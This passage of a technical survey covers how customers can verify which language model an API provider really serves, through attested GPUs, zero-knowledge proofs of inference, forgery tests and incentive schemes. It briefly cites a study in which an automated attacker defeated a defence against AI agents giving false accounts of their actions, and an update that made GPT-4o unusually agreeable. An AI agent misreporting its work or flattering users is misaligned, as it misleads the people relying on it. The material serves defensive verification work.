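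An encrypted connection proves which model ran only to the person at the other end. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a version in which the protected machine signs each answer, so anyone can check it later, including a customer who bought it through a reseller. This also prevents the attack from the previous section, in which the hosting company copies the owner's code and uses it to sign a cheap model's answers. The company can still copy the code, but it doesn't get the signing key.

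### The cost in speed

Protected hardware is slower mainly because it encrypts data and commands travelling between chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput (tokens produced per second) on Nvidia's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger loss on the same chip. Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200.

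| GPU | Source and conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Cai and colleagues, one request at a time | 15.4% |
| H100 | Cai and colleagues, 64 requests at once | 2.9% |
| H100 | Chrapek and colleagues | 4–8% |
| H100 | Wang and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 15.0% |
| H100 | Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| B200 | Asad and Grunseid, well configured | about 1–3% |
| B200 | Asad and Grunseid, standard software | 30–40% |

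Wang, Waqas and Smith report speed losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference in speed by the slower speed, so these percentages are the extra capacity a provider would need to serve the same traffic. The first token also took 21.8% to 27.8% longer to arrive.

Much of the variation comes from software and workload. On the B200, sending one instruction to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. In a synthetic test that sent about 181 instructions per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long, but this fell to 1.04 times when the software bundled the instructions together. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the slowdown on the H200 shrinks as a server handles more requests together and longer inputs, so it should be smaller for a busy commercial API.

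These benchmarks measured speed and did not test whether the protection works. Wang, Waqas and Smith even ran their machine with Secure Boot, a standard check on startup software, turned off.

### What the customer still has to trust

Attestation moves the customer's trust from the provider to the chip maker. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the customer relies on the maker's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Attestation also ties the provider to particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

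The customer also needs a reference value that somebody other than the provider can confirm. If the inference software is open source, anyone can inspect it and compute the expected measurement. If it's secret, the provider supplies both the measurement and the value to compare it with, so a match shows only that the software hasn't changed. That software could pass most requests to a cheaper model on another machine, and attestation would still identify the software correctly. Someone would have to read the code to discover the substitution.

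Physical access is a more serious problem here than in ordinary cloud computing, because the provider under suspicion may own the building where the server stands. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the protection Nvidia declares for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers have shown that people with physical access to a server can sometimes extract the keys that sign attestation reports. A provider with such a key could sign a report for a protected machine that doesn't exist and pass the check while running any model.

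Ristea and Mavroudis add that attestation cannot protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation infrastructure. A company that serves its own models on chips it designs might have that control.

### How a proof of inference works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A model provider can use one to prove that the committed weights produce a given answer to a given request, without revealing the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main components.

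The provider first commits to the weights, much as an owner commits to a trigger set. Unlike the owner, the provider can later prove facts about the committed weights without revealing them all. To answer a request, it runs the model, keeps every intermediate value, and expresses each step as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime. For steps that are awkward to write as equations, it proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. The customer then checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the answer, without needing the model.

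Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, which consists of very long sums. The sumcheck protocol lets the customer check such a sum without adding it up. For example, suppose the weights are (1, 2, 3, 4), the inputs are (5, 6, 7, 8), and the provider claims that multiplying each weight by the matching input and adding the results gives 70.

1. The provider blends the two halves of each list using an unknown X. The weights become (1 + 2X, 2 + 2X) and the inputs (5 + 2X, 6 + 2X). It multiplies these in pairs, adds the results, and sends g(X) = 8X² + 28X + 17.
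2. The customer checks that g(0) + g(1) = 17 + 53 = 70, then picks a random value for X, say 3. The lists shrink to (7, 8) and (11, 12), and their total should be g(3) = 173.
3. The provider blends the shorter lists in the same way and sends X² + 18X + 77. The customer checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 173, then picks another random number, say 2.
4. Each list is now a single number, 9 for the weights and 13 for the inputs. The customer checks that 9 × 13 equals the last polynomial's value at 2, which is 117.

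The 9 is a mixture of all four weights, 2×1 − 4×2 − 3×3 + 6×4, and the provider has to prove from its commitment that this mixture is right. A cheaper model's weights would almost certainly give a different number. If the provider lies about the total, it has to send a wrong polynomial in some round. Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of X, and a real system picks X at random from far more values than that, about 2¹²⁴ in the system that *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents, so the random choice nearly always exposes the lie.

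Each round halves the lists, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. In practice the customer doesn't have to take part, because the provider derives the "random" numbers from a hash of everything it has sent so far, which prevents it from choosing them freely.

### Proofs for large models in 2026

In 2024, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. Two systems released in November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, handle larger models much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which is meant to reveal, among other things, a routing service that secretly swaps models to save money. Solberg compares the two systems.

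| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, about 32 billion weights |
| Speed on one GPU | about 111 tokens per second | about 44 tokens per second (4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds) |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proof size | about 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB (about 141 MB) for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
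| Tokens checked | One by default | Every token in the reply |

The speeds in the table come from different GPUs and models. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only 16.15 billion of its weights for each token, so its computation is easier to prove than its total size suggests.

FlashProve works with closed models because its proofs hide the weights. By default, a proof shows only that one token is the committed model's most likely next token, so it doesn't show that the same model wrote the rest of the reply. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser rule. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short.

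Sable proves the whole reply, including where it stops and how the model made its random choices. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal all of them. This leakage rules Sable out for most of the expensive models that a dishonest provider would want to counterfeit. Checking a 4,096-token proof also takes the customer about 19 seconds on one processor core.

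Both systems add far more overhead than attested hardware. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, compared with about 2 cents for 4,096 input tokens on Claude Opus 4.6 at the March 2026 price quoted earlier. According to Song, a FlashProve proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to process the same input.

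According to Xia and colleagues, the company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. When noze examined the launch, Attestable had not disclosed its proof system, so outsiders couldn't judge whether a dishonest provider could forge a proof.

### The model in the proof and the model on the server

FlashProve and Sable prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, rather than the floating-point version that providers normally run. A proof requires exact results, but computers round floating-point numbers, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. A rounding difference can change one word of the output, which can then change everything after it.

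A provider that uses Sable has to serve this whole-number version to its customers. The converted Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. Two converted Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test. The change is modest, but customers should know that the proof covers a converted model.

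Song's FlashProve-Next runs inference as usual and checks randomly chosen pieces of it, allowing for rounding. The drawback is that, by default, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. Using a different model for an entire request makes nearly all of the computation wrong, so the check should catch it.

A provider can keep retrying until the random samples miss its errors, so there must be enough samples to make success unlikely even after many attempts. If half of the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 samples all miss the errors is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider has at most a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success, or about one in two trillion. Lowering the tolerated share of wrong computation to 10% takes 691 samples instead of 105 in each of three groups, and makes proving about 6.6 times as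 slow. The largest demonstrations so far are small. A proof with looser security settings took 450 seconds for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also saves work by checking only some of a model's layers, and reached Llama-2-70B, though in a single run.

### Whose weights, and which answers

A valid proof or attestation report shows that the provider used the weights it committed to, but not that they are the weights the model's owner released. A reseller could commit to Qwen3.5-9B, call it Claude Opus 4.6, and supply a correct proof with every answer.

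The customer therefore has to get the commitment from the model's owner. Anyone can compute it from an open model's downloadable weights, but the owner of a closed model has to publish it. Cai and colleagues suggest treating a closed model's name as a label for one fixed hash, so that a later swap would be revealed by a change in the hash. This wouldn't reveal a provider that had served the cheaper model from the start, because the hash would never change.

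The commitment also has to cover more than the weights. One conjecture was that the resellers of Gemini 2.5 Flash served the real model but cut its reasoning short, which a hash of the weights would not reveal. Song's design commits the provider to its hidden instructions and sampling rule as well.

Even with the right commitment, a proof covers only the answer it comes with. A provider that proves some answers can use the cheap model for the rest, which is forwarding again. With attested hardware, signing every answer is cheap enough to close this gap. With zero-knowledge proofs it would multiply the cost of the service, but a customer could ask for proofs of a random sample after receiving the answers. If the customer picks each answer with probability 1%, a provider that has cheated on m answers is caught with probability

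1 − 0.99^m,

which is 63% for 100 answers and more than 99% for 500. The provider can't rescue itself by running the genuine model afterwards, as long as the proof covers every token and the customer has a say in the random seed, because the genuine model would produce a different text. At Sable's ratio, proving one answer in 100 would add about 41% to 50% to the cost of computing the answers. The customer would have to treat a refusal as a failure.

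### Why the provider has to cooperate

A customer can send test questions to any API without permission, but cannot make a provider use attested hardware. An outsider also cannot produce a zero-knowledge proof, because that requires the model's weights and all the intermediate values. A reseller of a closed model doesn't have these either, so it can only pass on evidence from the owner. If a provider refuses to supply attestation or a proof, the customer can only test the model's output, for example with AuthPrint for images.

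Some of the infrastructure already exists. Wang, Waqas and Smith rented their protected H100 from Google Cloud. Anthropic has published research on similar servers in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, though the stated aims are to protect the company's model weights and its customers' data. The same hardware could prove which model answered if Anthropic chose to give customers the reports.

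Cai and colleagues reached their view of hardware after comparing it with the main software methods. Besides the style classifier and Model Equality Testing, both of which struggled with quantised copies, they examined these:

| Method | What they found |
|---|---|
| Asking the model what it is | Models gave their family and developer but not reliably their size or precision |
| Benchmark scores | An 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored 77.84% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 78.17% for the original |
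| Comparing answers word for word with randomness off | Over 100 questions, answers from APIs never exactly matched those from a local copy |
| Comparing token probabilities | The most sensitive software method, but results varied with hardware and software, and 4 of 11 providers gave no probabilities in March 2025 |

They concluded that no software method reliably catches a provider determined to cheat, and that trusted hardware is the most robust defence against swapping models through software. They saw getting providers to adopt it as the main obstacle. However, they tested the software methods against several ways of cheating but measured only the hardware's speed, so the case for its greater security depends on the chip makers' claims. They also set zero-knowledge proofs aside because large models would require too much computation. FlashProve has since handled a model with 400 billion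 weights, but proving an answer still takes dozens of times as long as computing it.

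## Choosing a check and testing whether it can be forged

Few providers offer attested hardware or proofs of inference today, so most verifiers must choose among checks that a provider might be able to forge. The choice depends on what the provider has promised and what each side can access. The verifier should write both down before sending any queries, because the same answers can pass under one promise and fail under another.

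### Fixing the claim

A provider that advertises an open model may be promising the released weights at their original precision, the same model at any precision, or merely some model from the same family. These promises need different tests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* used IRIS to compare providers of one open model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs of providers apart. The paper attributes the differences to quantization and low-level software. Some of these differences would break a promise to serve the original precision, but flagging them would be a false alarm if the providers had promised only the same model at any precision.

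A verifier that allows several precisions can prepare a reference for each and pass a service that matches any of them. This gives a counterfeit more chances to pass, so the threshold has to be stricter.

The provider's access determines which forgeries are possible. A reseller with only API access can imitate the claimed model or forward requests to it, while a provider that has the weights may also be able to make its own test inputs or copy a planted watermark.

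The verifier needs something to compare the answers with, such as the official API, its own copy of the weights, or a hash or key from the owner. Verification is hardest when the owner serves its own closed model, because outsiders then have no independent reference.

| Situation | Checks that remain meaningful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller of a closed model, and the owner signs answers | The owner's signature on every answer, covering the request and the model name | The customer has to trust the owner |
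| Reseller of a closed model, without signatures | Private, ordinary-looking prompts, compared with a fresh sample from the official API | Forwarding and imitation |
| Open model, any precision allowed | The rank-based test with private prompts, using a reference for each precision | Forwarding, and no test yet against a prepared provider |
| Open model, exact weights promised | Attested hardware, checked against the published weights | The provider has to cooperate |
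| Company hosting the owner's marked weights | Attested hardware or proofs of inference, checked against the owner's hash or commitment | The provider has to cooperate |
| Owner serving its own closed model | Attested hardware with a published hash, or comparison with earlier answers | Neither reveals a swap made before the first measurement |
| Image generator that an auditor has certified | AuthPrint, with secret pixel positions | Poor results on varied prompts |
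| Only the family or quality promised | New, difficult problems with known answers | Forwarding, and little evidence about which model ran |

The row for exact weights excludes text-based tests because Cai and colleagues found that they do not reliably detect subtle changes such as quantization. It also excludes proofs of inference because current systems prove computations on a version of the model converted to whole numbers.

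The table also leaves out frontier stitching, keyed triggers and fixed trigger sets, because a provider can forge or forward them too easily. The exception is the first use of a secret trigger set on an unprepared provider.

Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for regulators, who may face a provider with a reason to hide changes, and fingerprinting for researchers who want to know whether a model has changed since an earlier experiment.

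### How to run a forgery test

Most published accuracy figures come from tests on providers that made no attempt to pass. Before relying on a check, a verifier can ask a test team to play the dishonest provider:

1. The verifier fixes the scoring rule, the number of queries and the threshold. It sets the threshold so that the claimed model passes a chosen share of audits, such as 95%, under the settings that honest providers use.
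2. The verifier divides its queries into a sample for the team and a set that the team never sees.
3. The team receives the published method, the sample, a cheap model, and the same access to the claimed model that the provider has. It also receives a stated budget of money, time and queries.
4. The team builds a counterfeit and hands over one finished version.
5. The verifier runs complete audits on the claimed model, the untouched cheap model and the counterfeit, using the unseen queries.
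6. The verifier reports the share of audits each model passed, the counterfeit's scores on ordinary tasks, the cost of building it and the cost of running it.

The team needs to know the method because a check that stops an uninformed attacker may not stop an informed one. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) gives an example from related work on protecting AI agents against false accounts of what they have done. When an automated attacker knew how the SENTINEL defence worked, it succeeded in all 300 attempts on GPT-4o, compared with 295 when there was no defence.

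Fixing the number of queries in advance also protects honest services, since a verifier that keeps querying until a service fails will eventually fail an honest one. IRIS sets the number from a small trial on known models before it contacts the suspect service. In one comparison, this met the accuracy target for 87% of model pairs. Giving every pair the same number of queries, equal to the IRIS average, met it for 73%.

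Zhang, Li and Wang followed much of this procedure in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, but they chose the best counterfeit for each check by its score on the test itself. A real provider would have to choose before the audit, so the team should hand over only one version.

The unseen queries should resemble the verifier's future queries. If the verifier will keep asking the same kinds of question, it can hold back a random selection. If it plans to change the subject for every audit, it should hold back whole subjects, because a random split would overestimate how well the counterfeit would do on new ones.

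A forgery success rate is hard to interpret without the claimed model's own pass rate. Counterfeits of Phi-3-medium and Gemma 7B passed the style classifier about equally often, but the genuine Phi-3-medium failed it far more often than the genuine Gemma. If the verifier loosened the threshold until the genuine Phi-3-medium passed as often as the genuine Gemma, more counterfeits of Phi-3-medium would pass too.

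The result also depends on the size of the audit. The Phi-3 counterfeit trained against all three checks passed Model Equality Testing more than half the time until the audit used over 30 prompts, with ten completions of each. The best counterfeit trained against a single check passed less than half the time at 20 prompts. The verifier should therefore test an audit of the size it can run regularly, not a larger one.

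The team should also be allowed to use forwarding, but the verifier should report it separately, along with the share of ordinary requests that the filter forwards. Cost and quality also matter, because a provider gains little from a counterfeit that can pass only by using a model nearly as good and as expensive as the claimed one.

### When no forgery passes

Suppose none of 30 forgery attempts passes. If the true forgery success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

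p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

A counterfeit that passes nearly one audit in ten could still fail every audit in a test, making the check look perfect. When every attempt fails, the upper limit on the counterfeit's pass rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

| Attempts, none successful | 95% upper limit on the forgery success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
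| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

One success in 30 attempts raises the limit to about 15%. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* reports no successes in 300 attempts against its own defence and gives a limit of 1.3%. This is slightly above the figure in the table because the paper uses a two-sided interval.

Some of the 0.0% entries in the GhostPrint experiments are results of this kind. For example, Gemma 2B passed Model Equality Testing in none of 30 trials when it rewrote its answers to sound more knowledgeable. The trials were also not fully independent, because Zhang, Li and Wang drew them all from one stored collection of answers to 50 prompts, so the true limit is probably higher than 9.5%.

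Testing the same counterfeit more times gives a better estimate of how often it passes, but doesn't show whether another team with a larger budget or a better idea could build one that passes. A verifier with money for more testing may learn more by having a second team attempt a forgery than by running another thousand queries.

### When forgery pays

A provider doesn't need a perfect forgery, only a profitable one. Forgery pays when

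s × n > C + q × F,

where s is the saving per request, n is the number of requests, C is the cost of building the counterfeit, q is the chance of being caught, and F is the penalty, including refunds and lost customers.

For example, Miao and colleagues list the September 2026 prices of Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, they list $0.03 and $0.15. A request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.014 on Claude Opus 5.5 and about $0.0001 on GPT-OSS-120B, so a reseller that replaces Claude with GPT-OSS saves about $0.0139 per request.

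The other figures are assumptions. The reseller handles a million requests a month, a counterfeit costs $2,000 to train, and the penalty is $50,000. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the right-hand side is $2,000 + $5,000 = $7,000, and forgery becomes profitable after about 504,000 requests, around the middle of the first month.

Now suppose the verifier changes the test regularly, each new test requires a new counterfeit, and the provider risks the penalty once per test.

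| How often the test changes | Saving per test | Chance of being caught at which forgery stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | $166,740 | Pays even if the provider is certain to be caught |
| Monthly | $13,895 | 24% |
| Weekly | $3,207 | 2.4% |
| Daily | $457 | Never pays, because training costs more than the saving |

Changing the test is cheap by comparison. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Miao and colleagues estimate $0.96 for a new set of reference answers and $0.048 for an audit, so changing the test and running an audit every week would cost about $52 a year in API fees. Writing the new prompts would probably cost more.

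The table assumes that training to pass one test doesn't help with the next. If all the tests share a pattern, the provider pays the $2,000 only once. Forgery is then profitable even if the test changes daily, unless the chance of being caught is above about 0.9%. Forwarding requires no new counterfeit, so changing the test helps against it only if the provider's filter misses the new queries.

The penalty may also be far below $50,000, because an anonymous reseller can close and reopen under another name. A customer can increase the reseller's potential loss by paying in arrears or holding back part of the payment until after an unannounced audit.

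### Paying for quality instead of identity

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, try to change the provider's incentives without identifying the model. They define a provider's dishonest gain as

(price × tokens billed) − (actual cost per token × tokens generated),

and set an honest provider's actual cost equal to its price, so its gain is zero. A provider can increase the gain by running a cheaper model or by padding its answers. To limit this, the customer announces these rules in advance:

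1. The customer sends a batch of queries to each of several providers and measures the value of the answers minus their price.
2. The provider with the best result receives most of the remaining queries, as long as its average stays close to the second-best provider's result.
3. At the end, the customer sends the providers some further queries and accepts whatever they return. These easy profits reward them for behaving well earlier.

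The winning provider may still swap models, but only if the customer still gets roughly what the second-best provider would have offered. Cao and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind can guarantee the customer any fixed share of the extra value the best provider could offer.

In a simulation of a million queries to three providers, using mathematical problems that a program can score, the best provider earned more from the recommended strategy than from any alternative tested. That strategy gave the customer about 611,000 units of net value, compared with 808,000 if the provider had been honest. The customer therefore lost about a quarter of the possible benefit even when the scheme worked as intended.

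The scheme suits a large buyer or a platform that can score answers automatically and choose among competing providers. It assumes the providers don't collude and that a more expensive model always gives the customer better value. It doesn't help a researcher who needs results from one particular model.

### How a failed check misleads

The developer may have changed the model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then reversed it within four days, all without changing the model's name. A verifier using reference answers from the previous week could have failed every honest reseller.

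Smaller changes may be common. For each of the OpenAI model names that Ristea and Mavroudis studied, the most frequent configuration code appeared in only 7.2% to 18.8% of answers. A new code doesn't always mean that the model's behaviour has changed, but the verifier should still collect the reference and suspect answers at the same time.

Added instructions can have an even larger effect. When Miao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol a persona, a long neutral text to read first, or a preference for certain answer positions, the genuine model failed every audit. Before accusing a reseller, a verifier can run the claimed model with several plausible sets of instructions and see whether any reproduces the failure.

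IRIS is less sensitive to temperature. When only the temperature changed, it estimated that 4% of requests went to another model, compared with 53% when the underlying model changed.

Some failures happen by chance. If a verifier audits 24 honest endpoints with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is about a 71% chance that at least one will fail.

The verifier can strengthen the case by identifying the likely substitute, but only after ruling out these explanations. Miao and colleagues' method compares the answers with those of known models and picks the closest model. In simulations with five answers to each of five prompts, it picked correctly 98% of the time, but the real substitute was always among the candidates. If the reseller had only added an instruction to the claimed model, the method could still pick a model the reseller was not using.

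### How a passed check misleads

Suppose one provider in ten is dishonest, and honest providers pass 95% of audits. If an unprepared counterfeit passes 5% of the time, the chance that a provider is dishonest falls from 10% to about 0.6% after a pass. If the counterfeit has been trained to pass and does so 40% of the time, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. If it passes as often as the claimed model, the chance stays at 10%. The forgery success rate is therefore the figure to use when judging a pass, although most papers emphasise accuracy against unprepared providers.

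A pass also covers only the requests in the audit. The provider may treat other accounts, busy periods or long requests differently.

Once the verifier discloses the verification test, the old forgery success rate no longer applies. The verifier has to repeat the forgery test and give the team attempting the forgery everything the provider could now have. A "verification passed" badge should therefore include at least the date of the audit and whether the queries were public at the time.

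### What each result justifies

Fang and colleagues interpret a failed audit only as inconsistency with the reference endpoint under the tested conditions. Other results are interpreted with the same caution in the table.

| Result | What the verifier can conclude | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| One failed test of the answers | The answers differ from the reference under the tested conditions | Repeat with new queries and a fresh reference, and ask about settings |
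| Repeated failures that plausible settings don't explain, with a close match to a cheaper model | The provider probably served a different model, though perhaps not deliberately | Ask for a refund or change provider |
| A pass on a public or reused test | The provider is probably not substituting carelessly | Run a private test before relying on the service |
| A pass on a private test with a measured forgery success rate | Counterfeits like the test team's are less likely, at least for the tested requests | Repeat at irregular times with new queries |
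| A valid signature | The key's holder approved this answer | Check that the signature covers the request and the model name |
| A valid attestation report or proof | The attested software or committed weights produced this answer | Check that the reference hash or commitment came from the owner |
| A refusal to supply evidence the provider had promised | The provider has broken its promise, but the model remains unknown | Treat the refusal as a failed check |

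The evidence needed depends on what the verifier plans to do. A customer can reasonably change providers after two unexplained failures, since being wrong would do little harm. A public accusation of fraud needs further evidence, such as billing records or an admission, because none of these checks can show what the provider intended.
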